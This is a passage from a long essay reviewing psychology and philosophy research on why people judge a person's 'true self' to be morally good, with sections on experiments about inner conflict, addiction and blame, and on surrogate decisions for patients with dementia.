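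A larger gap is that every story stated the thing's "real essence" outright, whereas the good-true-self pattern appears when participants must decide for themselves what a person is really like. Rose and colleagues suspect that people tend to imagine good purposes, perhaps because they vaguely think of everything as part of a divine plan. That still leaves the question of why the imagined purposes are good.

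They had also not tested persons. The research on moral and artistic pursuits gives some reason to doubt that people think human beings exist in order to be moral. If people did think this, the participants should have preferred a life of moral excellence to a balanced one, and they did not.

### Why moral goodness in particular

Moral traits seem to matter more to people than other good traits, and an account based on social bonds can explain this. Strohminger and colleagues point out that people depend heavily on each other, so they may watch each other's moral traits closely. This would also explain why relatives see a deep change in a dementia patient who has lost his kindness.

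Research on how well people feel they know each other gives the idea some support. Christy, Kim and colleagues, in *The Reciprocal Relationship Between Perceptions of Moral Goodness and Knowledge of Others’ True Selves*, had 116 students read a stranger's description of himself or herself as either honest and caring or skilled and capable. Students felt they knew the caring stranger's true self better (3.74 against 2.95 out of 7). Another 248 students read about a good or bad roommate. They felt they knew more about him from information about his morals than about his competence, and more from favorable information than from unfavorable.

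The benefit of favorable information was about as large for competence as for morality. The importance of moral traits and the preference for good ones therefore look like separate effects. The social-bond account explains only the first, because someone who depends on other people has at least as much reason to learn who is treacherous as who is kind. The account works best as an addition to essentialism. People may see whatever they value in a thing as its core, and they value decency most in each other.

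In a third experiment, the researchers reversed the order and described a roommate as easy or hard to know. The 150 participants rated the roommate much higher on good moral traits when he was described as easy to know (5.15 against 2.85). This evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests, because a man whose roommate expects never to know him may just sound evasive.

### Filling in the blanks

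Brent Strickland offers a more charitable explanation. In the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *Is there really no such thing as the true self?*, he suggests that "true self" may refer to something real, the desires a person must satisfy to find life meaningful. Observers rarely know what these are in a stranger, so the most reasonable guess may be that they resemble the observers' own, even if the stranger insists that only money matters. As evidence that people often act against their deeper desires, Strickland cites Bronnie Ware, an Australian nurse whose dying patients commonly regretted working too much and neglecting friends and family.

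This explains why liberals and conservatives disagree without assuming wishful thinking on either side. It doesn't explain the results for things such as physics papers, which have no desires to guess at. It also predicts that people will rely less on their own values as they learn more about the other person. The readers who were told what Jim believed and regretted still judged him by their own morality, though they had read only a few sentences about him.

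Knobe speculates that people learn to associate rejected desires with bad ones. His idea is compatible with these explanations because it assumes that people judge the true self by goodness. People may also have learned that bad conduct often has an outside cause, which would fit the differences between the stories in the replication.

### Is it only praise?

"True" is often a compliment, as in "true friend", so participants may be reluctant to say that cruelty reflects someone's true self because it sounds like approval. Cullen, in *When do circumstances excuse?*, found that people's moral attitudes often predict their preferred explanation of an action far better than their beliefs about what the action depended on do. Lee and Feldman's nine-point question may have had the same problem, because people usually admire someone for being true to themselves.

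De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues tried to rule this reading out by telling 640 participants about the Iserlohn Institute, a fictional school in Nazi Germany that taught both academic subjects and Nazi ideology. Some participants learned that the school's real essence was the academic teaching, and others that it was the ideology. In the story, a new rector then abolished one or the other.

| Stated essence | Agreement that it was no longer the same institute after it became worse | After it became better |
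|---|---|---|
| Academic teaching | 6.00 | 4.45 |
| Nazi ideology | 4.04 | 5.46 |

If participants had only been voicing disapproval, they would have said in both cases that the institute was no longer the same after it became worse. Instead the answers reversed. But participants had just read what the essence was, so they could answer from the text. The experiment shows that people can set their approval aside when they are told what the essence is, which most true-self studies don't do. The biography experiment by Newman and colleagues is a better reply to the praise reading, because nothing in the biography told participants to rate the evil John as happier.

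A similar dispute concerns what people mean when they say that a changed man is no longer himself. De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, argue that Phineas Gage's family meant it literally when they said he was "no longer Gage". In a reply printed with their letter, Starmans and Bloom compare the phrase to "I'm just not myself today", which nobody takes literally. The two sides disagree about whether people think a man who turns bad still exists. But Starmans and Bloom accept that when someone becomes good, people see a true self that was already there, so their reply doesn't challenge the idea that people see the true self as good.

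*Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* suggests that personal identity is a dual character concept, meaning that it has two sets of criteria. For example, someone who runs experiments for a living is a scientist, but if she doesn't care about the truth, people may also say that she isn't really one. If "Phineas" works like this, the man after the accident is Phineas in one sense and not in the other. Participants who use their values to answer a true-self question would then be using the concept correctly, because values are part of it.

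Vanity is too weak to be the main explanation, and the pattern also appears in judgments of bands and papers, so it doesn't need a comforting motive. Social bonds can explain the weight of moral traits but not the preference for good ones. The remaining explanation is a general habit of seeing what one values at the core of things. This habit may work through purpose, or it may be part of the concept itself. The two possibilities are hard to separate because in most stories what is good about a thing is also its purpose. Rose and colleagues suggest looking for something that people assume has an evil purpose without being told so, such as a weapon or a malevolent spirit. If the habit works through purpose, people should see a demon that turns kind as less like itself.

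## Is it a mistake to read goodness into the true self?

The answer depends on what people mean by the true self. If there is no such thing, every claim about it is mistaken, including the claim that it is good. If people are asking which part of a person is worth living by, they have to use their values to answer. If the true self is whatever a person cares about most deeply, observers can be right or wrong about it, as they can about whether a man loves his wife.

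### A "hopeful phantasm"

Strohminger and colleagues conclude their review by arguing that the true self is a fiction. One reason is that what people place in it depends on their own values. The other is that no evidence can overturn the belief, since people will call a miserable or dishonest man good deep down even when everything he does suggests otherwise. They think that something that depends so much on the observer and can stay hidden forever cannot be a scientific concept. They add that the belief may still be useful, as some religious beliefs may be.

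Disagreement alone doesn't show that there is nothing to disagree about. The argument rests on how the disagreement arises. Liberals and conservatives read the same few sentences about Mark, the preacher or humanist at odds with himself, and gave different answers that matched their politics. If an observer would give the same answer whatever Mark was like inside, that answer is not evidence about him.

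But the observers' values did not fully determine their answers. Faraci and Shoemaker's *Good Selves, True Selves* breaks down the answers about Mark, partly in round figures, and shows how many participants placed both his feeling and his belief in his true self.

| Participants | Mark's feeling | Feeling only | Feeling and belief | Total who included the feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Desire for men | 57% | 30% | 87% |
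| Liberals | Disgust at same-sex couples | 38% | 43% | 81% |
| Conservatives | Desire for men | 26% | 42% | 68% |
| Conservatives | Disgust at same-sex couples | 68% | 20% | 88% |

Most people in both groups counted the feeling as part of Mark's true self even when they presumably disapproved of it, and the total barely changed among liberals. Observers' values mainly affected whether they also counted his considered belief. The split is also less lopsided than Knobe's description of the experiment suggested, since at most 62 percent of liberals could have counted the humanist's belief.

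The charge that the belief ignores evidence is also partly right. Participants did change their answers after reading that John was evil to the core, but in real life no narrator tells people what someone is like at the core. Strohminger and colleagues mean evidence from conduct, and it is hard to say what conduct would make someone give up the belief. The same is true of belief in a bad true self, which good behavior did not dispel among Umbres's villagers.

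### Two defenses of the true self

In his essay for the International Cognition and Culture Institute, Strickland replies that a word can refer to something real even if its users are wrong about what that thing is like. The Vikings thought lightning was bolts that Thor hurled, but their word for it still referred to lightning. Strickland equates the true self with the desires that make a life meaningful, which researchers could study by asking people directly or by recording what they regret on their deathbeds.

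This is a good answer to the claim that checking is impossible, but it is less convincing about the role of the observer. Vikings who talked about lightning all meant the same flash, but two observers of Mark may mean different parts of him. Strickland thinks it plausible that what gives people's lives meaning corresponds almost perfectly to what they consider virtuous, but the deathbed regrets he cites don't show this. Some of them, such as not having chased one's dreams, have little to do with virtue. And if a dying man regretted having been too soft on his rivals, Strickland's method would place ruthlessness in his true self, so even if this true self exists, it need not be good.

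Sparby, Edelhäuser and Weger (2019), in *The True Self. Critique, Nature, and Method*, defend the existence of the true self more directly. They find it unclear what Strohminger and colleagues mean by calling it radically subjective. This could mean that its contents are arbitrary, that they rest on a choice without grounds, or that they come from culture and biology. In each case, people could still be wrong about themselves. For example, someone who values money and believes he is rich is mistaken if he has none.

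They also argue that science can study hidden things, since scientists invented the microscope to see them. Some things are hidden only because they take time to appear. The self would not show in any single moment of a life, just as no single word contains the whole meaning of a sentence. They therefore want researchers to study long stretches of a life.

Sparby and colleagues think a cruel man can be good deep down in the sense that he has a capacity for good. He can presumably still act well, and one good act would show that his essence was not evil. But they recognize that, by the same reasoning, everyone also has a capacity for evil. So they describe the true self more abstractly, as whatever unifies the good and bad acts of a life, the way a plot unifies a drama. On this view the true self need not be a fiction, but it is not inherently good, so people who assume that it is good would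 still be making a mistake.

To study it, they propose that small groups of researchers examine their own experience in five steps:

1. They compare different accounts of the true self and imagine possible future lives.
2. They recall decisions, illnesses and crises in which they felt they had lived up to their true selves or failed to.
3. They imagine changing their job, nationality, interests and so on, to find out which changes would alter their sense of who they are.
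4. For several weeks, they note when they feel more or less at one with themselves.
5. They act on what they have found and observe what happens.

Sparby and colleagues report no results from this procedure, which seems unlikely to solve the problem it is meant to solve. Every step relies on a person's sense of who she is, and Lee and Feldman's participants saw their own true selves as overwhelmingly good. If Pierpont had followed the steps while he was a preacher, he might well have felt that he failed his true self whenever he gave in to desire. After he stopped fighting his desires, he might have felt the same about his years of preaching.

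### A question about how to live

Perhaps it is a mistake to expect a factual answer to the question of who someone really is. When someone asks which side of her is the real one, she is often deciding what to do, and ranking her desires by strength wouldn't help her. A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* asks what would be lost if psychologists replaced the contrast between the true and the superficial self with one between the life we would like to live and the life we do live. If people mean the second contrast when they talk about the true self, an observer who uses her own values to say who Pierpont really is has understood the question.

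On this view, a claim about a man's true self is about what he should live up to, not a forecast of what he will do. That would explain why misanthropes saw a man's reform as true to him even though they were quicker than others to expect a relapse.

It matters whose values define the true self. The philosophers Nyholm and O'Neill discuss the true self in connection with deep brain stimulation, a treatment in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* summarizes their view as holding that which features people consider part of a person's true self depends on which features that person values, a point the article questions. In the experiments, however, observers' judgments depended largely on their own values. A theory on which the person's own values define her true self is close to Frankfurt's, and it does not entitle an observer to overrule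 those values.

The evaluative view also can't justify everything participants said. Many suspected that Maria, who was satisfied with her life of chasing celebrities, felt differently about it deep down. Whether she did is a question of fact. An observer may judge that Maria's life is not worth living, but it doesn't follow that she secretly agrees.

Disagreement is another problem. If a liberal and a conservative who argue about Mark's true self are each only reporting their own values, they don't contradict each other, although both would surely say that they do. If one side of Mark really is better than the other, then either the liberal or the conservative is wrong, but the error is moral, and no discovery about Mark's mind would expose it. They might instead disagree about what Mark should do, as a couple might disagree about where to live, without either having a fact wrong.

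On all of these accounts, people cannot settle a moral question by appealing to the true self. Someone who says that Pierpont should accept his desire because it is who he really is must already have decided that the desire is acceptable. This is a serious loss, because people often appeal to the true self to give each other reasons.

### What Huckleberry Finn cares about

An observer can also be right about someone who is wrong about himself. The standard example in philosophy is Huckleberry Finn, the hero of Mark Twain's 1884 novel. Huck is traveling on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes, as he was raised to, that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when he meets two slave hunters he can't do it, and he tells them the man on the raft is white.

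The philosopher Jonathan Bennett saw this as a conflict between Huck's morality and his sympathy, which Bennett regarded as just a feeling. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, thinks that Huck has noticed how much Jim is like him. On the raft he constantly sees Jim talk, think and worry much as he does, and he finds himself apologizing to Jim, which no one in his society would do to someone they regarded as less than human. Huck never concludes that Jim is his equal, but he is reluctant to betray him largely because he has come to see him as a person, and Jim's being a person is also what would make the betrayal wrong.

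Arpaly contrasts Huck with Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is profitable. The grocer does the right thing by accident, but Huck does it for the right reason, although he attributes it to weakness. She calls him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge". If she is right, an observer who says Huck is good deep down recognizes a fact about him that he has missed.

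Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck is so unaware of his own goodness. When Twain revised the scene for a reading tour in 1895, he added a line in which Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. On this reading, Huck is uncertain rather than acting against a settled judgment. Holton thinks people could act for moral reasons with no idea that they are doing so, but he would find it surprising and would want an explanation in each case. If such people are rare, observers should be slower to contradict what someone sincerely says about himself.

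Readers may also be kinder to Huck than the book justifies. In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) argues that a careful reading supports neither Bennett's lesson nor Arpaly's, especially given the last part of the novel, where Huck goes along with his friend Tom Sawyer's callous and needless manipulation of Jim. Holton sets these chapters aside because he thinks Twain stopped portraying Huck's mind carefully in them. He may be right, but a reader who had already decided that Huck was good deep down would also want to set them aside.

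Holton also points out that people admire Huck after reading many pages about him and Jim, so philosophers can't change the story and assume that readers would react in the same way. The participants in the experiments read only a few sentences about the people they judged. Even if Arpaly is right about Huck, that doesn't show that the participants saw anything comparable in those people.

### What makes a motive someone's own

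If Huck's considered opinion doesn't represent him, we need another account of what does. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) reject the idea that one part of the mind, such as reason, is the real person. They think an action expresses a person to the degree that its motives fit into their whole personality. Motives fit well if they are deep and don't conflict with the person's other deep beliefs and desires, so a feeling can express a person as well as a reasoned conviction can. Pierpont's desire and his faith both seem to have been deep, but they conflicted, so on this theory neither fully expressed him while he was a preacher. Many participants said something similar about Mark when they chose both.

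In *Self-expression*, Sripada (2015) picks out a smaller part of the mind as a person's deep self, namely her cares. He thinks that caring differs from ordinary desire in four ways. Someone who cares about a thing wants it for its own sake, wants to go on caring about it, tends to judge it good, and has emotions that depend on how it fares. His example is Katya, who wants to catch a bus to get to a class that she needs for a medical degree. She wants all of these things because she cares about people who are suffering. If she could take a pill that removed that care, she would feel some loss, but she wouldn't mind losing a desire that served none of her cares.

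Sripada also describes a man with a puritanical upbringing who calmly judges that sex is sinful. Sripada thinks this judgment may reflect only the man's training, and unbridled lust might do more than cool reasoning to show him where he really stands. This resembles the liberal view of Pierpont, but Sripada's test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of homosexuality. To apply it, we would ask whether Pierpont would have felt a loss if a pill had removed his desire, and whether he would have felt one if it had removed his faith. Both answers could be yes, because on Sripada's view a person's cares can conflict.

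Sripada uses the theory to explain moral responsibility. McConnell objects in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?* that the theory wrongly implies that people struggling to recover from addiction are responsible for their relapses.

Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, accepts that people can have cares they don't know about, but he denies that blame depends on them. He imagines that Huck overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in. Huck would still be to blame, even though he would be acting against everything he cares about. So would a naturally generous admirer of the novelist Ayn Rand who scornfully refused to help a charity out of a belief in selfishness.

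A defender of the theory could say Huck must care a little about property rights. Rudy-Hiller answers that people can feel bound by a rule they don't care about, as when someone who has kept kosher since childhood realizes that the rules mean nothing to her. He also points out that almost any act reflects some care. Even the unwilling addict presumably cares about pleasure, yet Sripada doesn't think the addict's craving is part of him. Rudy-Hiller admits it would be nice to know how ordinary people judge such cases.

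His argument relies on the idea that Huck is good deep down. But if people can fully blame someone for an act that didn't come from his true self, researchers can't infer what people think of his true self from how much they blame him.

### A bad care that runs just as deep

Huck, the puritan and the admirer of Ayn Rand all have better hearts than principles. In each case the deeper side is also the better one, so these examples can't show whether readers identify the real person by what is deep or by what is good. Arpaly mentions the opposite type, people with good convictions who behave badly, such as a liberal who crosses the road when he sees someone of another race.

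Suppose a man sincerely believes in equality but also cares about the dominance of his own race in all four of Sripada's ways. He wants it for its own sake and would miss the feeling if a pill removed it. He catches himself admiring people who share the feeling, and his mood depends on how his race is doing. On Sripada's theory, this care belongs to the man's deep self, and his belief in equality may not. An observer who says that only the belief is the real him must be judging by something other than depth.

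Knobe and Roedder's story about Jim's pull toward discrimination is close to this case, but they don't specify how deep the pull is, and participants may have assumed it was shallow.

A fair experiment would describe a good impulse and a bad one as equally deep, check that readers believed it, and then ask which impulse reflected who the person really was. If readers still favored the good impulse, a guess that it was deeper would not explain the preference. But someone who thinks the question is evaluative would expect the same result and see no error in it. Researchers would also need to ask a factual question, such as how the man would feel after taking the pill. If readers predicted that he would be glad to lose a passion that the story says he would miss, their moral views would be distorting their judgment of the facts.

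### The benefit of the doubt

Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people do something more limited than assume everyone is good. Their work began with JoJo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf. JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, grows up to share his father's values and tortures a peasant on a whim. Wolf thought that JoJo was not responsible, because nobody with his childhood could have turned out well. Participants disagreed, rating his blame at about 5 out of 7, compared with about 6 for a torturer without such a childhood.

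Faraci and Shoemaker's next stories, which first appeared in *Huck vs. JoJo* (2014), are about a white man called Tom. In some versions he grows up in New Orleans, where he learns to respect everyone equally, but later decides to become a racist. In others he grows up on an isolated island, where he is taught that he has a duty to humiliate people who aren't white. At 25 he sees a black man trip and fall. He either acts on his beliefs and spits on the man, or goes against them and helps him up. Participants rated how much blame or praise Tom deserved on a scale from 1 to 7.

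| Tom's upbringing | Blame for spitting | Praise for helping |
|---|---|---|
| Taught him respect | 6.68 | 4.28 |
| Taught him racism | 5.40 | 5.40 |

Faraci and Shoemaker then gave the stories to 307 new participants and also asked whether the act expressed Tom's true self. A racist upbringing again reduced the blame for spitting. It also made his spitting, but not his helping, seem less an expression of who he really was. Faraci and Shoemaker say this pattern in the true-self ratings explains the pattern in praise and blame. But going by their own coefficients, the ratings seem to have accounted for only about 0.12 of a total effect of 0.54, or a little over a fifth.

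The good-true-self pattern can explain why a bad upbringing excuses a bad act but doesn't reduce the credit for a good one. But Faraci and Shoemaker think it can't explain what people said about the Tom who learned respect. They blamed him for spitting much more than they praised him for helping. If people assume that everyone is good deep down, his deliberate wrong should seem less his own than his helping.

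One reply is that spitting on someone is worse than helping him up is good. Faraci and Shoemaker answer with an experiment by Knobe, in which the head of a company adopts a policy without caring how it will affect the environment. People tend to say he harmed the environment intentionally if the policy harms it, but not that he helped it intentionally if the policy helps it. This evidence is indirect, because someone can intentionally do something that isn't true to him. Newman and colleagues' experiment on praise and blame supports their point better, since deliberate wrongs seemed to participants about as true to a man as deliberate good deeds.

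Faraci and Shoemaker propose that people give others the benefit of the doubt when something outside the person could explain what he did. The Tom from the island has his upbringing as an excuse, but the Tom from New Orleans and the head of the company have none. In Mark's case, liberals can point to his religious upbringing and conservatives to unruly emotions. The idea also fits Lee and Feldman's replication, in which the gap between good and bad changes was widest where an outside influence was easy to imagine.

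This doesn't explain why people accept such excuses for bad acts but don't discount good ones in the same way. A 2015 Oxford University Press blog post calls it "downright puzzling" that people's moral views shape some judgments of praise and blame but not others. Faraci and Shoemaker answer that blame can hurt, so people want to be surer before they blame someone, whereas undeserved praise does little harm.

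That rule is sensible for deciding how to treat Tom, but less so for finding out what he is like, because a good upbringing is as much an outside influence as a bad one. An observer who infers "this isn't who he really is" from "we should be lenient with him" is drawing a conclusion about Tom's mind from a reason unrelated to it.

Faraci and Shoemaker also warn that participants may mean different things by blame. It can be contempt for someone's character, criticism of a decision, or anger at being disregarded, and only the first is clearly about who the person is. They suspect that the leniency also depends on distance, since no participant was the person Tom spat on. They suggest asking participants how angry they would be in the black man's place, knowing how Tom grew up. If the two Toms then made them equally angry, the leniency would have come from their distance from the harm rather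 than from anything about Tom.

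## What happens when people use these judgments to decide for someone else?

People who speak for somebody who can't speak for herself are in much the same position as a value learner told to defer. They have a record of what she said and did, some of it contradictory, and must work out which part to act on. In medicine, the usual standard is substituted judgment, which tells relatives to choose what the patient would choose if she still had her faculties. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, put it as a question that most clinical ethicists have asked themselves: "What would they say, if we could talk to them right now?" The question is hardest when the patient can still talk and says the opposite of what she used to say.

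### Margo

Margo had advanced Alzheimer's disease. According to *The problem of value change*, she listened to the same songs again and again and did not remember her caretakers' names, but she enjoyed reading and painting, and Firlik, who wrote about her, described her as one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that, years before she became ill, Margo had stated that if she ever developed dementia, she would not want treatment for a life-threatening illness. In this scenario, she now has such an illness, doctors can cure it, and she says she wants them to.

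The traditional view in law and bioethics is that the earlier refusal takes precedence. A decision binds others only if the patient had mental capacity when she made it, meaning roughly that she could understand and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. Margo had capacity when she gave her instructions, known as an advance directive, and she doesn't have it now. *New VSED Advance Directive* applies the same reasoning to people who direct their caretakers to stop giving them food and drink in late dementia. On this view, a patient who later shows that she wants to drink has not revoked the directive, because she would have to understand it to revoke it.

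Frankfurt's theory also supports this conclusion. *Dementia, Advance Directives, and Second‐Order Volitions* (2026) argues that the earlier self should usually prevail, particularly when the patient can no longer form second-order volitions and so cannot meaningfully repudiate her old values. On this view, Margo has become something like Frankfurt's wanton, because she wants to live but has no view about which of her desires should move her.

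Walsh, in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, considers the traditional view inadequate, though it is the received one among philosophers, and notes that clinical practice gives more weight to what patients want now. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, argues that the decision should depend on which wish is authentic, and that in many cases the directive should give way. *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (2022) discusses a Dutch doctor who in 2016 complied with the euthanasia directive of a patient with severe dementia. Prosecutors charged her with termination of life on request and, alternatively, with murder. A district court acquitted her of both, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the decision.

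Older people themselves seem to judge a decision by the person's life story rather than her capacity. Toomey (2021) surveyed 235 American seniors and interviewed 25 about when the legal system should recognize a person's decision. Nearly all of them asked whether the decision followed from her life story, rather than looking to the state of her brain at the time or the values that define her.

### Deciding for a stranger, a friend or oneself

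In a 2023 book chapter, the bioethicist Brian Earp and his coauthors reported giving members of the public a version of Margo's case, in which a patient with dementia lacked capacity and her current wishes contradicted her earlier instructions. Among participants who judged that the patient was still her true self, the overwhelming majority chose to follow her current wishes.

Those participants all decided for somebody else. In a larger experiment, reported in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues asked 1,445 Americans to decide for a stranger, their best friend or their own future self. Participants imagining themselves or their friend first said whether that person, if already cognitively impaired, should be treated for an otherwise fatal illness. For the stranger, called Robin, the researchers assigned a preference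 at random. Participants then watched a 30-second time-lapse video of nature, meant to suggest that years had passed.

In the second half of the story, the patient is in their seventies, has lost many memories to Alzheimer's disease, and generally doesn't recognize their family. They now also have the illness, and their wish about treatment is the opposite of what it was before. Patients who now want treatment seem happy, and those who now refuse it seem depressed. Some participants read that the patient insisted on the new wish, and others read that the patient expressed it less emphatically.

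Most participants followed the patient's later wish. Seventy-two percent would treat a patient who had come to want treatment, and 60 percent would withhold it from one who had come to refuse it. The answers depended a good deal on who the patient was.

| Patient | Followed a later wish for treatment | Followed a later wish against treatment | Thought the patient who now wanted treatment was still the true self | Thought the patient who now refused it was still the true self |
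|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% | 75% | 59% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| Oneself | 59% | 54% | 51% | 53% |

This is a problem for substituted judgment. Among people who had said they would refuse treatment, 41 percent wanted that refusal to bind their own future selves, but only 22 percent would hold a stranger to the same refusal. Participants treated their best friend almost exactly like a stranger. If people mean what they say about themselves, relatives who think they are doing what the patient would have wanted will sometimes do the opposite.

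The comparison has a weakness, however, because only the stranger's earlier preference was randomly assigned. Participants who refused treatment for themselves held that view a minute before the second story and presumably still held it when they answered. Their apparent loyalty to the earlier choice may partly be their present opinion about life with dementia. Participants were also at most 51 years old, and people who have dementia might see the matter differently.

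Toomey and colleagues suggest that people know their own true selves directly but have to guess at other people's. A follow-up, *A qualitative study of true self judgments, epistemic access, and medical decision-making* (2025), examined participants' written reasons. People deciding for themselves more often appealed to direct knowledge of who they were. People deciding for others relied more on rules of thumb, such as that an expressed wish is probably authentic, or that a wish from a time of clearer thinking probably reflects the person better. These rules favor different wishes in Margo's case.

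Participants who thought the patient was still their true self were also more likely to follow the later wish. This is only a correlation. Both answers came from the same questionnaire, and someone who had decided that a cheerful old man should get his treatment would naturally also say that he was still himself. The link was about equally strong for strangers, friends and oneself when the later wish was for treatment, but when the later wish was to refuse treatment, it was weak for strangers and undetectable for friends and oneself. If people followed a wish because it came from the true self, the link should not depend so much on what the wish was.

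One possible reason is that people find it easier to believe in a true self that wants to live. Participants saw the happy stranger who wanted treatment as truer to himself than the unhappy one who refused it (4.26 against 3.80 on a six-point scale). But happiness and the wish to live always went together in these stories, so either could explain the difference. The researchers also didn't analyze participants' opinions about dementia or refusing treatment, so this experiment can't show whether people read their own values into the patient. Evidence on that question comes from judgments about addiction and other people's conduct.

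### The drug that made Jim a better man

Relatives of people with addictions often say that the person they knew is gone. One mother wrote that her son "was not the same person anymore". For *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, Earp and three coauthors ran six experiments, with 3,620 participants in all, to try to explain such remarks.

They first told participants about Jim, a 27-year-old who either became addicted to drugs or recovered from addiction. On a scale from 0 (the same person) to 100 (a completely different person), participants rated the newly addicted Jim 74 and the recovered Jim 65, so even recovery seemed to make him a rather different person. The gap between the ratings vanished in the next experiment, which used the same stories. In a larger repetition of the first experiment, it shrank to 71 against 67, which was not statistically reliable.

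The gap returned when the stories described how people's character changed. In the fourth experiment, 1,178 participants read about one of five people, such as a science teacher or a truck driver, who started or stopped taking a medicine or a recreational drug and became more or less responsible and reliable as a result. Participants rated how far the person had moved from their true self, with higher numbers meaning further. The rating was 81 for people who started a recreational drug and became worse, and 27 for people who gave one up and became better.

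This still leaves it unclear whether participants objected to the drug or to its effects. In the fifth experiment, mentioned earlier, either a medicine or an illegal drug made Jim better or worse, which separated the two. The 576 participants placed him further from his true self when he became worse than when he became better (82 against 63), and the drug's legality made no detectable difference. So they did not simply think of illegal drugs as something foreign that takes a person over. They even thought Jim had changed least as a person when the illegal drug improved him (68, against 75 to 77 in the other three versions).

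The results only partly fit the good-true-self pattern. Under that pattern, the medicine should have had the same effect on whether Jim seemed the same person. Instead, when he took it, he seemed to have changed about equally whether he became better (75) or worse (76). Earp and his coauthors mention chance as one possible reason.

A score of 63 is high for a change that supposedly revealed the real Jim. It means participants thought a drug that made him good had also moved him some way from his true self. In the fourth experiment, people whom a medicine had improved scored only 38. Those stories generally gave the person a goal in life, such as Jim's childhood dream of becoming a poet, and the researchers cut the dream from the fifth. Perhaps participants saw a good change as a return to the real person only when they had some idea of who that person was. Otherwise, they may have attributed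 the kindness to the pill. This would be an exception to the pattern in the stories about Tom's upbringing, where participants let outside influences excuse bad acts but didn't discount good ones.

The sixth experiment is the most useful for Frankfurt's question because it varied what Jim himself wanted. Before a medicine changed his character, he wished to be either a "bad boy" or "good old Jim", and the change either matched that wish or went against it. The research on inner conflict lacked this kind of comparison, although the experiment concerns a change of character instead of an impulse. The 636 participants placed Jim further from his true self when the change was bad (81 against 55) and when he had not wanted it (74 against 59). Whether the change was good or bad accounted for about three times as much of the variation as whether he had wanted it (partial eta squared of 0.21 and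 0.07).

So endorsement counts, which contradicts the strong reading of Knobe's claim that second-order desires are not what matters. It counted about equally for good and bad changes, so the result also does not support the suggestion, from the experiment on praise and blame, that a person's approval matters only when the conduct is bad. But endorsement mattered much less than goodness. Someone who decided for Jim the way these participants judged him would consider what he wanted, but would often give more weight to whether it was good for him to want it.

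Clinics already tell people with addictions that treatment will give them their identity back, and Earp and his coauthors think such messages could be especially effective. Families may also find comfort in the idea that recovery brings out the real person. In *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity*, Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2022) mention a different kind of campaign, which would persuade the public that people with addictions are still the same people. The choice matters for someone who regards addiction as part of who he is, because the first message implies to his family that he is wrong about himself, while the second leaves him to decide whether it is part of him.

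### Explaining what someone did

Deciding for someone also means interpreting her past choices. A choice that came from her own values is evidence of what she wants, but one that came from stress or bad company may not be. Cullen suspected that people sort choices into these two kinds partly by whether they approve of them. Observers who assume that a person is good deep down will blame her circumstances when she does something they think is bad.

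Cullen's first experiment was a variation on the story of Mark. In this version, Mark believes that homosexuality is wrong, but he is attracted to men and has vowed to remain celibate. After a bad fight with his father, he shares a bottle of wine with his friend Bill, and they have sex. Participants rated eight explanations for this, half about Mark himself (for example, that he is gay) and half about his situation (for example, the influence of his new friends). Cullen analyzed the answers of 364 participants, who also completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to gay men. Participants with more positive attitudes tended to favor explanations about Mark more (r = 0.32) and explanations about his situation less (r = −0.45).

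These participants might have had different beliefs about the facts, since some people regard sexual orientation as a passing response to circumstances. Cullen tried to rule this out in a second experiment by telling some participants that Mark had rarely felt attracted to Bill or to other men. They took in the information, since they thought he was less likely to sleep with Bill again. But it lowered their ratings of only two of the eight explanations, that Mark was gay and that he was attracted to men, whereas moral attitudes predicted both kinds of explanation. The test is imperfect because the story had already described Mark as attracted to men, and the contradiction may have confused participants.

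Cullen found the same relationship among 202 Indian participants, who disapproved of homosexuality much more than the Americans did and attributed Mark's behavior much more to his situation. Once he took their attitudes into account, nationality made no further difference. He also found that people with more positive attitudes toward Muslims were more inclined to think that a woman's conversion to Islam reflected her true self (r = 0.40), and that attitudes to abortion predicted how people explained a student's decision to end her pregnancy.

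In another experiment, participants read about an American of the early 1800s who either kept slaves or helped slaves escape. Some also learned that a family from the other part of the country had adopted him as a baby, and that he would otherwise have lived quite differently. Learning this led participants to see the slave owner's conduct as much less expressive of his true self (by 0.73 standard deviations) and to blame him less. It had almost no effect on judgments of the man who helped slaves escape, though his upbringing was just as much a matter of luck.

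Cullen's last experiment comes closest to everyday disagreement. Sam grew up in a liberal or a conservative family and voted either as his parents did or for the other side. Breaking with one's family is hard, so a conservative vote is better evidence of Sam's convictions if he grew up in a liberal home. Participants recognized this to some extent, rating Sam's vote as 0.64 points more reflective of his true self on a seven-point scale when he had broken with his family. But agreement with the participant's own politics mattered more, raising the rating by 0.92 points. Conservatives were especially reluctant to believe that someone who left a conservative family for liberalism did so because of his most cherished values, while both sides accepted that explanation about equally for someone who moved the other way. When Sam voted as his parents did, participants were more willing to attribute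 his vote to his upbringing if his politics were opposed to theirs.

The effect is modest. Sam's politics, his family's and the participant's together accounted for about a tenth of the variation in these explanations. The evidence that beliefs about the true self produced the bias is weaker, since the relevant result for the whole sample became statistically reliable only after Cullen removed 13 outlying answers. A participant could also project her own opinions onto Sam, and so give the same explanations, without any theory of the true self. If she thinks that liberal policies are plainly better, she may naturally assume that people become liberals by seeing this and remain conservatives because something, such as their upbringing, stops them from seeing it.

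### "That isn't really him"

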